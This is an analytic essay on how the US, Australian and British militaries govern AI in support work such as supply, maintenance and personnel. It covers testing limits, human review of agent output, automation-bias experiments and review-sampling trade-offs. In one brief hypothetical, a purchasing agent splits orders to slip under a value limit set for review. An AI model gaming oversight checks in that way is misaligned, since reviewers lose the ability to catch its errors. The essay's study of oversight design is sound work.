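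- **Supply chain attacks** corrupt a component before the service receives it.

The act also requires security standards for AI that extend the department's existing ones, including its certification scheme for contractors. Another section set a June 2026 deadline for a team drawn from across the department to assess AI models. The team must write common standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. Other provisions call for protected environments where staff can experiment with AI, a steering committee on its future, and AI lessons in the annual cybersecurity training. It is unclear how much of this the department finished on time. Because these duties are set by law, they are harder to drop than duties set by a memo, and officials cannot waive them to speed up a project.

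Appendix G protects people only if units follow it, so the Marine Corps plan would put AI rules into commanders' readiness inspections, in which inspectors visit a unit and compare its work with checklists. A corporal who has never read the plan might have to show an inspector which AI tools the supply office uses and who owns them. Inspections give commanders a reason to care about the rules, since a poor result reflects on them, but they can also reward tidy paperwork. An inspector would learn more by planting a wrong part number in a drafted order and seeing whether the storekeeper catches it.

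### Narrow agents and repeated tests in Australia

The Royal Australian Navy's approach is to limit AI to what it calls Min-AI, short for minimum AI, meaning just enough to make an existing system "more discerning, effective and safe". Each Min-AI agent is a product of machine learning with bounds and one specific purpose. The Navy expects to use these agents first to support commanders in jobs like planning missions, combining data and managing networks.

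A narrow purpose makes a system easier to test because it limits the possible outcomes. A gearbox agent that can only send an alert or stay silent can make two kinds of mistake, a false alarm or a missed fault, and engineers can work out the consequences of each. If a general agent can also ground the helicopter, order a gearbox and email the supplier, its mistakes can combine in ways that nobody has listed. But a service needs many narrow agents, and somebody has to test how they behave together.

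Restricting a system's outputs doesn't reduce the number of inputs it may receive. The 2016 Pentagon study that the Navy quotes on lost communications also found that checking an autonomous system's response to every possible input will "exceed the capability of conventional testing". If 12 conditions affect an uncrewed cargo boat, including wind, visibility and the position of the nearest ship, testing every combination of ten settings for each would require a trillion tests. At one a second, they would take more than 31,000 years and still leave out how conditions change during a voyage.

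Older software has the same number of combinations, but engineers can read its rules. If a float switch works at 10 centimetres and at 12, they have good reason to expect it to work at 11. They have much less assurance about how a learned model will behave between tested points, because nobody wrote its rules. The Navy warns that a learning system will eventually choose its own features to tell things apart. A model that looks for rust might learn to recognise the lighting of the dry dock where engineers photographed the rusty hulls. It would pass every test with photographs from that dock and then miss rust at sea. An autonomous boat may also be out of contact when it meets an untested case, so nobody can correct it.

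The Navy wants evidence of bounded behaviour, which is proof that a system will stay within set limits even when nobody can predict exactly what it will do. It expects that AI could help produce mathematical proofs of this kind. One common approach pairs a learned planner with a simple program that can overrule it. A boat that travels at 10 knots and needs 60 seconds to turn away covers about 310 metres before the turn takes effect. With 20 metres allowed for position errors, the simple program must take control at least 330 metres from a forbidden line. Engineers can prove that this works for every course the planner might choose, without trying each one.

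The proof depends on its assumptions. A false satellite signal could put the boat a kilometre from its calculated position, and a strong current could make the turn take longer than assumed. The boat could also stay behind the line and fail to deliver its cargo, so the Navy still needs trials to test delivery.

Testers also need to repeat tests when software changes. The Navy wants to run an automated set of tests covering the whole system after every small change. Repeating flight tests that often would take a long time. To be 95% confident that a drone fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 flights in a row without a failure. At eight minutes each, that is 400 hours in the air. If a software update changes how the drone flies, the earlier flights provide little evidence of its current reliability. A simulator could run the 3,000 flights overnight, but it would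 find only the kinds of faults that its designers had made it able to simulate.

The strategy extends testing to operations, where an enemy may find a way to fool a system and operators may have to reprogram it quickly. They would then need to retest it rapidly before anyone trusts it again. The Navy's Maritime Warfare Centre leads its testing, which the strategy separates from Autonomous Warrior, a series of demonstrations with industry. A successful demonstration shows that a system can do a task, but not how often it would fail.

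The Navy promises to work with defence lawyers so that non-weapon systems also comply with the law. Its rule that they must be "capable of operating" lawfully is fairly easy to meet, because an operator can still break the law with a boat that passes, for instance by sending it out with a broken camera and no proper lookout. An approval would be more useful if it listed the equipment that must be working before each departure.

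### Code written by AI

Repeated testing matters more now that AI writes much of the software. Harper reported that the Pentagon's instruction on mission software, in force since 8 September 2026, treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for it and must give it the same review and security tests as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security.

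In the gearbox program, a change to the alert threshold, or to the calculation that converts sensor readings into vibration, would need special approval. A new menu colour would need only ordinary review. The distinction is not always clear, because a new colour that makes a red warning hard to see affects safety.

Developers must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. If researchers later discover that a model tends to produce faulty date calculations, the department can look up which programs contain its code. The instruction also requires the services to verify the performance of every AI-enabled capability before deployment and keep measuring it in use, no matter who wrote its code. This may partly fill the gap left by the missing policy on national security systems.

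Human review will be the bottleneck. If an AI system writes 30,000 lines of code in an afternoon, a careful reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour will need 100 hours to read them. Automated tests can find many faults first, but a person must still take responsibility for the result.

### Principles and responsible officers

These procedures are based on five principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some of these translate directly into tests. Traceable means that the relevant staff understand how a system was developed and how it works. Reliable means that it has well-defined uses and is tested for safety and effectiveness within them, as Semper Admin sets out for the Marine Corps. Governable means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. A gearbox model that nobody can switch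 off without grounding the fleet is arguably not governable, however accurate it is.

M-25-21 still refers agencies to the Pentagon strategy that put the 2020 principles into practice, and the principles remain in the Marine Corps order and the weapons directive. But the newest top-level document, from the White House in June 2026, uses a different list. Its terms "reliable" and "controllable" largely overlap with "reliable" and "governable" in the 2020 principles. It has no close equivalent to "equitable", apart from the ban on ideological bias. The 2020 principles could disappear from the service rules as officials revise those rules to match the White House list.

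Britain puts more emphasis on making named people responsible. The Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, requires the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and project teams to assess the risks of their proposals. Riskier proposals need approval from more senior people. An organisation could therefore approve its own system for issuing alerts about office printers, while a system that screens personnel for promotion would need approval from a higher level.

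A large service could use both the Australian and the British kinds of officer. The Australian Accountable Officer answers for one capability and is more likely to know why a particular gearbox alert keeps failing. The British officer oversees AI across an organisation and is better placed to notice if three teams have bought the same faulty model.

### The complaint about slow approvals

The usual complaint is that an authority to operate takes too long to obtain. According to Courtney, all three US military departments routinely take three to six months or longer to grant one, while the Pentagon now wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. If a company releases a model every two months and approval takes five, staff will always be at least two versions behind. They may also turn to unapproved tools. In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered the creation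 of a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, but Courtney objects that it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay.

Duplicated testing and approval cause part of the delay. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified a model for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. In the Army, approval for an office network does not carry over to equipment in the field. Courtney proposes a certificate that every service would recognise, with several levels of assurance, along with a standard list of each system's AI components. Courtney would also add simulated attacks to operational tests.

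Sharing evidence between services is better than dropping the checks, although only some of it can be shared. The Navy could reuse the Air Force's review of the code, because the code is the same on a ship, and skip the months it takes to establish that the file is free of malicious code. It could not reuse the failure rates, and its testers would still have to run the model on turbines, because a turbine in salt air may wear differently from a jet engine.

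In the earlier example of 1,000 pumps, the model saved $950,000 a month, so a six-month delay in approving it would cost $5.7 million. On the more reliable pumps, the same model lost $140,000 a month. A fleet manager who doesn't know which kind of pump the fleet has could reasonably start using the model at once and measure the results, because the worst outcome is a few months of unnecessary repairs. This approach would not be reasonable for replacing inspections with the gearbox model, because the first evidence of a mistake might be a crash. Nor would it be reasonable for the promotion screen, because a sergeant may leave the service before anyone finds the missing commendation.

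## Whether people can check what the machine produces

Many rules for support software rely on a person to read the output and reject it when it is wrong. Whether that person is officially in the loop or on the loop, the check works only if they can find errors and stop them.

Suppose an agent at a naval depot drafts 1,000 orders a day, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 33 hours of staff time, or a full shift for just over four people. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors let two wrong orders through. If they rush, spending one minute per order and catching only half the errors, they save about 17 hours but let ten through. Rushing therefore saves time overall only if each of the eight extra errors takes less than about two hours to correct.

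### What a reviewer needs

More time helps reviewers catch only some errors. Anyone who reads the quantity should notice an order for 400 oil filters at a depot that normally buys 40. But catching an order for seals made of the wrong rubber takes skill, because a clerk who doesn't know that fuel will eat through them could study the order for hours and see nothing wrong.

Even a skilled reviewer sometimes needs independent information. If the stock record shows no bearings but the shelf holds six, an order for six more will look right on every screen that draws on the record, so someone has to check the shelf to find the error.

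A reviewer who finds all three errors still needs the authority to refuse the orders. Supervisors in the US Army's maintenance pilot have that authority over fault reports. A junior storekeeper may not have it in practice if the software offers only "approve" and "comment", or if each refusal needs the signature of an officer who wants the orders sent by noon.

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert. Researchers call the opposite tendency, rejecting good output, algorithm aversion. If the depot's reviewers catch 18 of the 20 wrong orders but also reject 5% of the 980 correct ones, they send back 67 orders, 49 of them needlessly.

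### Aircraft silhouettes and West Point cadets

The best-known test of automation bias in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In it, 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

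People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while people with more knowledge understand its limits. The differences are modest, and the rates include switches from wrong answers to right ones. We can learn little from these rates about storekeepers, who have more than ten seconds to decide. The pattern matters more, because it suggests that a very short course could increase reliance on AI, though this is a guess because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

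In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages appear to be based on all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the rates estimated by a statistical model, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

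The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. They switched after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested and 4.6% from one described as still in testing. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for support work, because a depot could tell reviewers how often the agent had been wrong in tests.

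Cadets and the public had almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, at 44.4% and 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust. The cadets' 516 rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias "could be effective". The results are consistent with that, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways. The army had selected them, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also better at the task, scoring 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. The model adjusted for practice scores but could not adjust for selection or the test date.

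The test also differs from a depot's work because the cadets identified each aircraft before they saw any advice. They had an answer of their own to defend, while a storekeeper who opens a completed order does not. A depot could copy the experiment by having storekeepers draft a few orders themselves before they see the agent's version.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), there was strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike might kill many civilians. The Australian Army Research Centre also ran realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force, and participants did not always take the AI's data into account. People are likely to be much less wary of a machine-generated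 order for oil filters. The Israeli result may apply better to a gearbox alert, because a mechanic knows that a mistake could kill a crew.

### Experiments closer to support work

The experiment most like checking orders involved greenhouse gas figures. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues showed 2,784 people in the United States tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven, four of which had wrong suggestions, counted towards the results.

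Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions on the screen. If ten of the depot's wrong orders had garbled quantities and ten broke a rule about compatible parts, reviewers with these rates would catch about eight of the first ten and three of the second. A second reviewer would help less if both people tend to miss the same errors. If each catches 90% of errors independently of the other, only one wrong order gets through every five days, but if neither knows about rubber seals, both will approve orders for the wrong ones.

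Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, which gives some support to the Marine Corps' instruction to distrust output.

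Beck's participants were paid online workers with no stake in the figures, and a storekeeper who has to explain a missing part to an engineer has more reason to be careful. But more than half of the suggestions that counted in the study were wrong, compared with one in 50 at the depot. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who see 49 good orders for every bad one may therefore do worse than Beck's participants.

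Workload also affects whether people use automation. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army laboratory study in which 17 military aviators completed four simulator trials. Software that was 70% or 90% reliable could take over any of four tasks, including resource management. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was high. This was often sensible, since using the software for an additional 10% of the time was associated with a score about one point higher. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. A depot that asks its storekeepers whether they trust the agent may therefore learn little about whether they check its orders. However, the sample was tiny, and the study measured use of the software, not errors that people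 missed.

Experience can help people catch a machine's errors, but medical evidence suggests that even experts miss many of them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

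Other studies of experts are more reassuring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in only about 7% of pathologists' cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there were few cases to compare, but it may have made the errors more severe. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies with clear bias asked online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. Storekeepers who know their ship's equipment will probably do better than online workers, but the radiologists' results are a good reason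 to measure whether they do.

Personnel work may be more vulnerable, because a promotion decision can't be checked with a physical count. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people saw hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI. Participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. Members of a promotion board can open the full records, which should help, but only if they have time to read them.

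These experiments provide little evidence about authority, because participants could generally reject the advice without asking a superior. Kahn and colleagues warn that an organisation could itself cause errors by ordering staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Teaching reviewers to be sceptical would not solve that problem.

### What the services teach

The Royal Australian Navy's "trust but verify" training can work only if the software used in exercises is sometimes wrong. If an ordering agent performs perfectly for a week of training, the trainees learn that checking is a waste of time.

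The Navy also expects to need new specialists: technicians who combine conventional repair skills with something like network administration, data specialists who understand both data analysis and maritime warfare, and testers who keep checking systems that go on learning after they enter service. At the depot, a technician might find that the stock feed stopped on Sunday, a data specialist might notice that most of the wrong orders come from one catalogue, and a tester might rerun 500 old orders after each update. These specialists could reduce the number of errors that reach the people reviewing the day's orders, though they would not review those orders themselves.

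All the Navy's commanders, operators and decision-makers would need a basic understanding of autonomous systems, probably including some machine learning. In 2020 the Navy acknowledged that it lacked many of the essential skills and would have to compete with other employers for software engineers and data analysts.

The US Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), a service-wide message numbered MARADMIN 214/26, requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to complete a one-time online course of about 45 minutes by 31 December 2026. New Marines have 12 months after entry-level training to complete it. Civilian staff are encouraged but not required to take it, even though many of them do office work with the same tools.

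The message states that the course "emphasizes awareness rather than technical expertise". It is meant to make Marines want to keep experimenting with AI, in a "risk-informed" way, to work faster. A course like this can teach a clerk that language models invent regulations, but catching the mistake requires knowing which regulation is real, and the course cannot teach that. Units will record who completed the course, but completion does not measure how many errors a Marine catches. The Corps authorised all Marines to use GenAI.mil in January, so some will have used it for most of a year before they take the course.

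Intermediate and advanced courses are due in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, these courses may reduce automation bias more than the basic course does. A useful test would be to give some Marines the basic course and others the intermediate one, then have both groups check the same 200 drafted orders.

### The 2021 complaint about missing people

In October 2021 the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) reviewed six US naval strategy and planning documents and concluded that they neglected the people who would work with the machines, whom it called the "missing ingredient". For example, it noted that the Navy's 2021 strategy for intelligent autonomous systems left people out of its definition of the subject. A memo on Project Overmatch, an effort to combine crewed and uncrewed forces, directed one office to provide the new force but gave no similar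 order to the personnel office.

Most of the documents included promises to recruit and train an excellent workforce, but CNA criticized them for not specifying how machines would change the jobs, staff numbers and training required. CNA reviewed only documents and did not examine schools or ships, so some of this work may have been under way elsewhere.

Later plans address the complaint about training fairly well, at least for the Marine Corps. According to the Semper Admin Portal, the Pentagon told the services in January 2024 to plan how they would assign people to data and AI roles. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Available Artificial Intelligence and Data Management Training Solutions* (2025) listed the existing courses. The U.S. Marine Corps' *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Programs* (2026) sought nominations for project work at the Naval Postgraduate School, which can give a few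 Marines much deeper knowledge than an online course.

These messages are weaker on staffing, since none specifies how many people a supply office needs to check an agent's output or how long they should have for each item. An office that adopts the agent because of a shortage of clerks is unlikely to have four spare people to review 1,000 orders. The cargo drone battalion with untrained maintainers had a similar problem in 2024, three years after CNA's review.

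### Surveying the seabed without going to sea

Automation can also take away the experience that reviewers learned their skill from. A thesis published on The Forge, an Australian defence education site, describes how this could happen to the Royal Australian Navy's hydrographers, who measure the seabed and coastal waters for charts and operations.

Hydrographers have traditionally sailed survey ships, run the sonar and recorded the data by hand. According to the thesis, they will instead plan missions for robotic craft, supervise them remotely and check data that AI has already processed. They would need to understand robotics, data science and how AI reaches its results, and would need less seamanship than earlier surveyors did.

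A robotic craft can collect terabytes of sonar data in one mission. AI can remove false echoes ("noise") and label rocks, sand and wrecks. Suppose the software deletes the thin vertical echo of a sunken ship's mast as noise. A hydrographer who has surveyed wrecks from a boat might recognise the mast in the raw data, but someone who has only seen cleaned data might not know what a mast looks like there, and the chart would then show safe water above the wreck.

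Reviewers may also have less time to check each part of a survey. Australia now pays companies to do much of its national surveying, and they generally cover about three times as much seabed as the Navy's ships did. According to the thesis, the hydrographic office is understood to have neither requested nor received more staff to process and check the extra data. If the same number of people must check three times as much data, they have a third as much time for each patch of seabed.

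The thesis recommends that the Navy keep a group of "intelligent customers", people skilled enough to judge the companies' data and manage their contracts, and that military survey teams regularly do complex surveys to keep their skills. Those surveys could also provide an independent check if a team measured an area that a contractor had already charted and compared the results.

The thesis relies on public documents and does not measure any loss of skill. Hydrographers may have been losing practice anyway, because the Navy diverted survey ships to other duties such as border protection. The Navy has adopted little of the technology. It cancelled the main project for autonomous surveying, and its teams still mostly use conventional sonar on small boats. The thesis is therefore a plausible forecast, and the Navy still has time to record how well its current surveyors find errors before their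 jobs change.

Depot storekeepers could lose the ability to check the machine's orders. Today's storekeepers can spot a strange order because they have written thousands of ordinary ones, but their successors may never have written any. Having each storekeeper draft 20 orders a week by hand would preserve some of that skill.

### Every order, a sample or only the unusual ones

The depot could check only a random sample of orders, hold only those that look unusual or hold only those above a certain value. The table compares these options under the following assumptions. A careful review takes two minutes per order and catches 90% of the errors in the orders reviewed. Alerts for unusual orders pick out 100 orders containing 12 of the 20 errors, and another 50 orders, containing one error, exceed the value limit.

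| Method | Orders reviewed | Staff hours | Wrong orders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order, carefully | 1,000 | 33 | 18 |
| Every order, at one minute each, catching half | 1,000 | 17 | 10 |
| Random sample | 100 | 3.3 | About 2 |
| Alerts for unusual orders | 100 | 3.3 | About 11 |
| Limit on value | 50 | 1.7 | About 1 |

Sampling stops few errors, but it is a good way to notice that the agent has got worse. A sample of 100 orders contains two wrong ones on an average day. If an update triples the error rate, the sample will contain about six. With the old error rate, a thorough check would find six or more on fewer than two days in 100, so a supervisor who sees six has good reason to pause the agent. The sample has to be random, because storekeepers who pick the orders themselves may choose the ones that are quickest to check.

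Alerts make much better use of reviewers' time, but they miss errors that look normal. If the agent has bought the wrong seal every week since March, the software will treat that seal as routine. Reviewers may also be less careful when checking items the software does not flag. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a similar trade-off in health care, where an AI tool that withheld some predictions reduced the harm from automation bias but led to more missed cases.

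A limit on the value of orders placed without review restricts the financial loss from each mistake. With a limit of $5,000, the 19 wrong orders below it could waste at most $95,000 a day. But price does not reliably indicate danger, since a cheap seal can ground a helicopter. The depot would also need a list of parts that always require review, and it would have to apply the limit to each item's daily total so that the agent could not avoid review by splitting an order.

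The last three methods work better together. Reviewing the 100 unusual orders, the 50 expensive ones and a random 100 of the rest would take about eight hours and stop about 12 wrong orders. The rushed review stops fewer and takes twice as long. Careful review of everything would stop about six more than the combined methods and take another 25 hours. The extra time is worth spending if a wrong order takes more than about four and a half hours to put right, which is unlikely for oil filters and very likely for a part that a ship needs before it sails.

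All of this depends on the 90% catch rate. The depot can measure that rate by planting wrong orders and blocking them before they reach a supplier. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The depot should also record which kinds of error they miss. If they catch nearly all the wrong quantities but few of the wrong seals, a third minute per order will help little, and the orders for seals should go to a technician.

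## How the service strategies differ

When a supervisor pauses an ordering agent to check its work, the depot's orders are more accurate but take longer. Senior leaders decide, largely through their strategies, how much time a service can spend on such checks. They also decide which support tasks to fund first, who is accountable for the results and how to judge whether the software has helped.

The Royal Australian Navy released its long-term strategy in 2020 and followed it with a four-year campaign plan. The US Department of the Navy's 2021 strategy is a plan for research and investment, while the Marine Corps' 2025 implementation plan is a list of tasks. In January 2026 the Department of War set a faster pace for all the American services. The Department of the Air Force, which runs the Air Force and the Space Force, aligned its strategy with the Department of War's and announced it on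 20 April in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* (Department of the Air Force, 2026). The Department of the Navy announced a new strategy in July in *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (U.S. Navy, 2026).

| Strategy or plan | Support work | Who is accountable | Deadlines and measures | Speed and assurance | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
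| Royal Australian Navy, 2020, with its campaign plan | Repair, readiness, small cargo flights | Human command; a one-star officer leads innovation | Common control by 2025; detailed measures classified | Trust in proportion to risk | Assist commanders; far fewer operators per craft |
| US Department of the Navy, 2021 | Cargo, casualty evacuation, staffing and training | Left to a separate execution plan | Five measures of military effect | Risky research, but safe and reliable systems | Add to existing forces; reduce some workloads |
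| Marine Corps, 2025 | AI across the Corps | A responsible office for each task | Quarterly reports; several targets read "X" | Extra care where safety or rights are at stake | Mostly assist |
| Department of War, January 2026 | Office work, through GenAI.mil and agents | One leader per project | User demonstrations by 9 July 2026; speed, use and effect | Speed first | Redesign work around AI |
| Department of the Air Force, April 2026 | Maintenance, supply, personnel and back-office work | "Mission Owners" | No dated targets | Enough evidence for a quick decision | Assist staff and free them for other work |
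| U.S. Navy, July 2026 | Mainly data and document classification | A council sets priorities; the lowest suitable level decides on risk | Mostly fiscal 2027; time from data to effect | Speed first | Assist, with twice as many AI specialists |

### One control system for Australia's craft

The Royal Australian Navy's strategy covers twenty years and deliberately gives designers principles rather than singling out particular technologies. Systems should be easy to use, reduce the mental load on commanders, work with the Army and Air Force, and suit Australian conditions, from Antarctic water to the tropics. Designers should also plan to keep upgrading hardware and software, because the Navy assumes any technical lead will be temporary.

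Another principle is sovereign control, which means Australia must be able to trust and govern the data and algorithms that direct its craft. If a cargo boat's software kept miscalculating tropical currents and only its foreign maker could change it, the Royal Australian Navy might have to wait for the maker's engineers or a foreign government's permission. In its campaign plan, the Navy asks for the ability to modify systems at sea without such restrictions. It does not expect to build everything in Australia, and it wants the control system to work fully with those of its allies.

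In 2020 the Navy called this project a common control system. The campaign plan describes a "Common Control Environment", a set of protocols, policies and standards that every uncrewed craft must meet, whoever makes it. A common standard saves more work as the number of kinds of craft grows. Connecting six kinds of craft separately to five kinds of control station takes 30 connections, and a seventh kind of craft adds five more. If each craft and station connects to a common standard instead, engineers need only 11 connections, and the seventh craft adds one. The Navy hopes this will let it bring new craft into use in days instead of years. However, a flaw in a shared part of the standard, such as the "stop" message, could affect every craft in the fleet.

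Common control would also reduce the number of people the Navy needs. When it wrote the campaign plan, the Navy used an average of four people per platform. In the short term it wants one person for every four platforms, and later one for a whole swarm. Twelve cargo boats would need 48 people at the old average and three at the short-term target. The Navy presents this as a way to prevent overload, but whether it does depends on how often the boats need help. If four boats each need ten minutes of attention an hour, their operator is busy for 40 minutes, and must handle both boats if two need help at once.

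The campaign plan is more precise than most strategies about when machines should assist people and when they should take over. It borrows five modes from American research:

- An automator has nearly all the relevant information, and a person would only slow it down.
- A decider works out a solution, but a person may need to check it against facts the machine lacks.
- A recommender relies on past data, so a person should be ready to disagree when circumstances change.
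- An illuminator finds patterns that help a person analyse a problem.
- An evaluator tests ideas that a person has come up with.

The same service can reasonably use an automator to replace people in reordering air filters and an evaluator only to assist them in planning supplies for an unfamiliar war.

The Navy published the campaign plan that it had promised in 2020. The plan is undated, but its foreword mentions the AUKUS partnership of September 2021, and its timetable for common control starts in 2022. The Navy planned to define the standards that year, demonstrate them in simulations and small trials in 2023, test them with working craft in 2024 and start using them with operational systems in 2025. It is unclear whether the Navy met the 2025 date, or whether it carried out the review of the whole strategy planned for 2024. The Navy keeps the detailed measures and the forward work plan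 classified, so outsiders would find it hard to judge the results.

Some of Australia's plans are less cautious than others. The Navy wants prototypes that can deploy early in a crisis, before they have completed the formal process for entering service. Trials should record what a prototype can do about a stated problem, rather than which formal test requirements it fails, and a "battle-worthiness assessment" should give the commander a clear picture of the risk. A commander could then accept an unfinished cargo drone because the alternative was having none. That decision would rest on evidence about the specific system, which makes it easier to defend than a general preference for speed.

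### Research in 2021 and tasks in 2025

In 2021, the US Department of the Navy was instead deciding how to divide research money. Private companies were already making many of the advances it needed, so it listed "Naval Unique Needs", areas where companies would not invest without naval funding or leadership. These include work in harsh environments and operations against an enemy. By this reasoning, the department could buy warehouse software from a company but would have to pay for research on a cargo boat that keeps working while an enemy jams it.

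One of the strategy's nine goals is to use intelligent autonomous systems to staff, equip and train the force better. The strategy also has a seven-part technical framework, which engineers are to use when they look for gaps. One part is sustainment, which includes maintenance, training and logistics. The strategy leaves the assignment of responsibilities to a separate execution plan.

The department chose five measures of success: effects on targets, survivability, operational readiness, capacity and the pace of operations. These measures suit some support work much better than others. A forecast that keeps more helicopters fit to fly would raise readiness, and a planning tool that gets more ammunition to an island would raise capacity. A program that halves the time a clerk spends on housing claims would barely change any of the five, though it might matter a great deal to the families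 waiting for the money.

The department wanted basic research to be "highly risk tolerant", because nobody can predict which experiments will succeed, but it expected the resulting systems to be safe, secure and reliable. This division is sensible because a crew can die if a gearbox alert fails, whereas a failed laboratory project only loses money.

The Marine Corps plan of April 2025 is much closer to a work schedule. It assigns tasks to responsible offices, calls for quarterly progress reports and sets up transformation teams to help the Corps adopt the technology. A team working beside supply clerks could notice, for instance, that most of an agent's mistakes come from one badly labelled catalogue. Headquarters would be unlikely to see that pattern in a summary.

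Several of the plan's numerical targets, however, still read "X" instead of giving a figure. If the target is to train X supply clerks by September and the responsible office reports that it has trained 200, nobody can tell whether the office is ahead or behind. If headquarters fills in the number after seeing the report, the target can't be used to judge the office's progress. The Corps may have meant to set the figures once the offices had studied what was possible, but it seems at least as likely that it issued the plan unfinished, since the plan also cites a White House budget memo that had lapsed 20 days earlier.

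Even with its blanks, the plan lets an inspector ask the named office what it has done each quarter, which is more than the 2021 strategy allows without its execution plan. But the inspector cannot judge whether the answer is good enough. The Corps' predictive maintenance work has the same gap.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Secretary Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Three concern fighting and two concern intelligence. The other two, which the Department of War groups under "Enterprise", are GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents. Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a "playbook" for building and deploying agents quickly and securely, so that offices can change how they work. One of the fighting projects, Agent Network, covers decision support from campaign planning onwards, so it might extend to supply planning.

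Each project has a single leader, who works with a sponsoring organisation and demonstrates progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Each project had to hold a first demonstration with its future users within six months, by 9 July 2026. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. The department's digital and AI office ranks these follow-on projects by speed and impact.

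Putting a single leader in charge could fix a weakness in support work, where often no one office is clearly responsible. If a purchasing agent cannot read the stock records, that leader has to find out why and explain the delay at the next monthly meeting. But monthly meetings also favour work that shows quick results. A team can show a new version of a form-filling agent every month, but it will have little to show during five months of collecting records of cracked gearboxes.

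In the memorandum, Hegseth also ordered measures of projects' deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and he wants the last two to be the main basis for deciding which tools keep their funding. Usage alone is a poor guide. A travel-form assistant that 100,000 people open every week would score much higher than a gearbox alert that sounds three times a year, even if each alert saves a helicopter. A good measure of mission effect would correct this, but it is much harder to produce than a count of log-ins.

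The memorandum lists approvals, testing, certification, contracting and hiring as possible "blockers". Officials who refuse a request for data from the digital and AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding adjusted after a review. The memorandum's most direct statement on risk is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

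Hegseth does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues the aims people intend. If he means that, the department is accepting that some of its systems will not. In an office, alignment can also mean that everyone concerned has agreed on a plan. If he means that, he is mainly telling staff not to wait for a consensus. The second meaning fits slightly better because the surrounding passage is about learning speed and adoption rates. With either meaning, the statement is plausible for a program that drafts letters and much less so for one that replaces gearbox inspections, and Hegseth does not distinguish between them in the memorandum.

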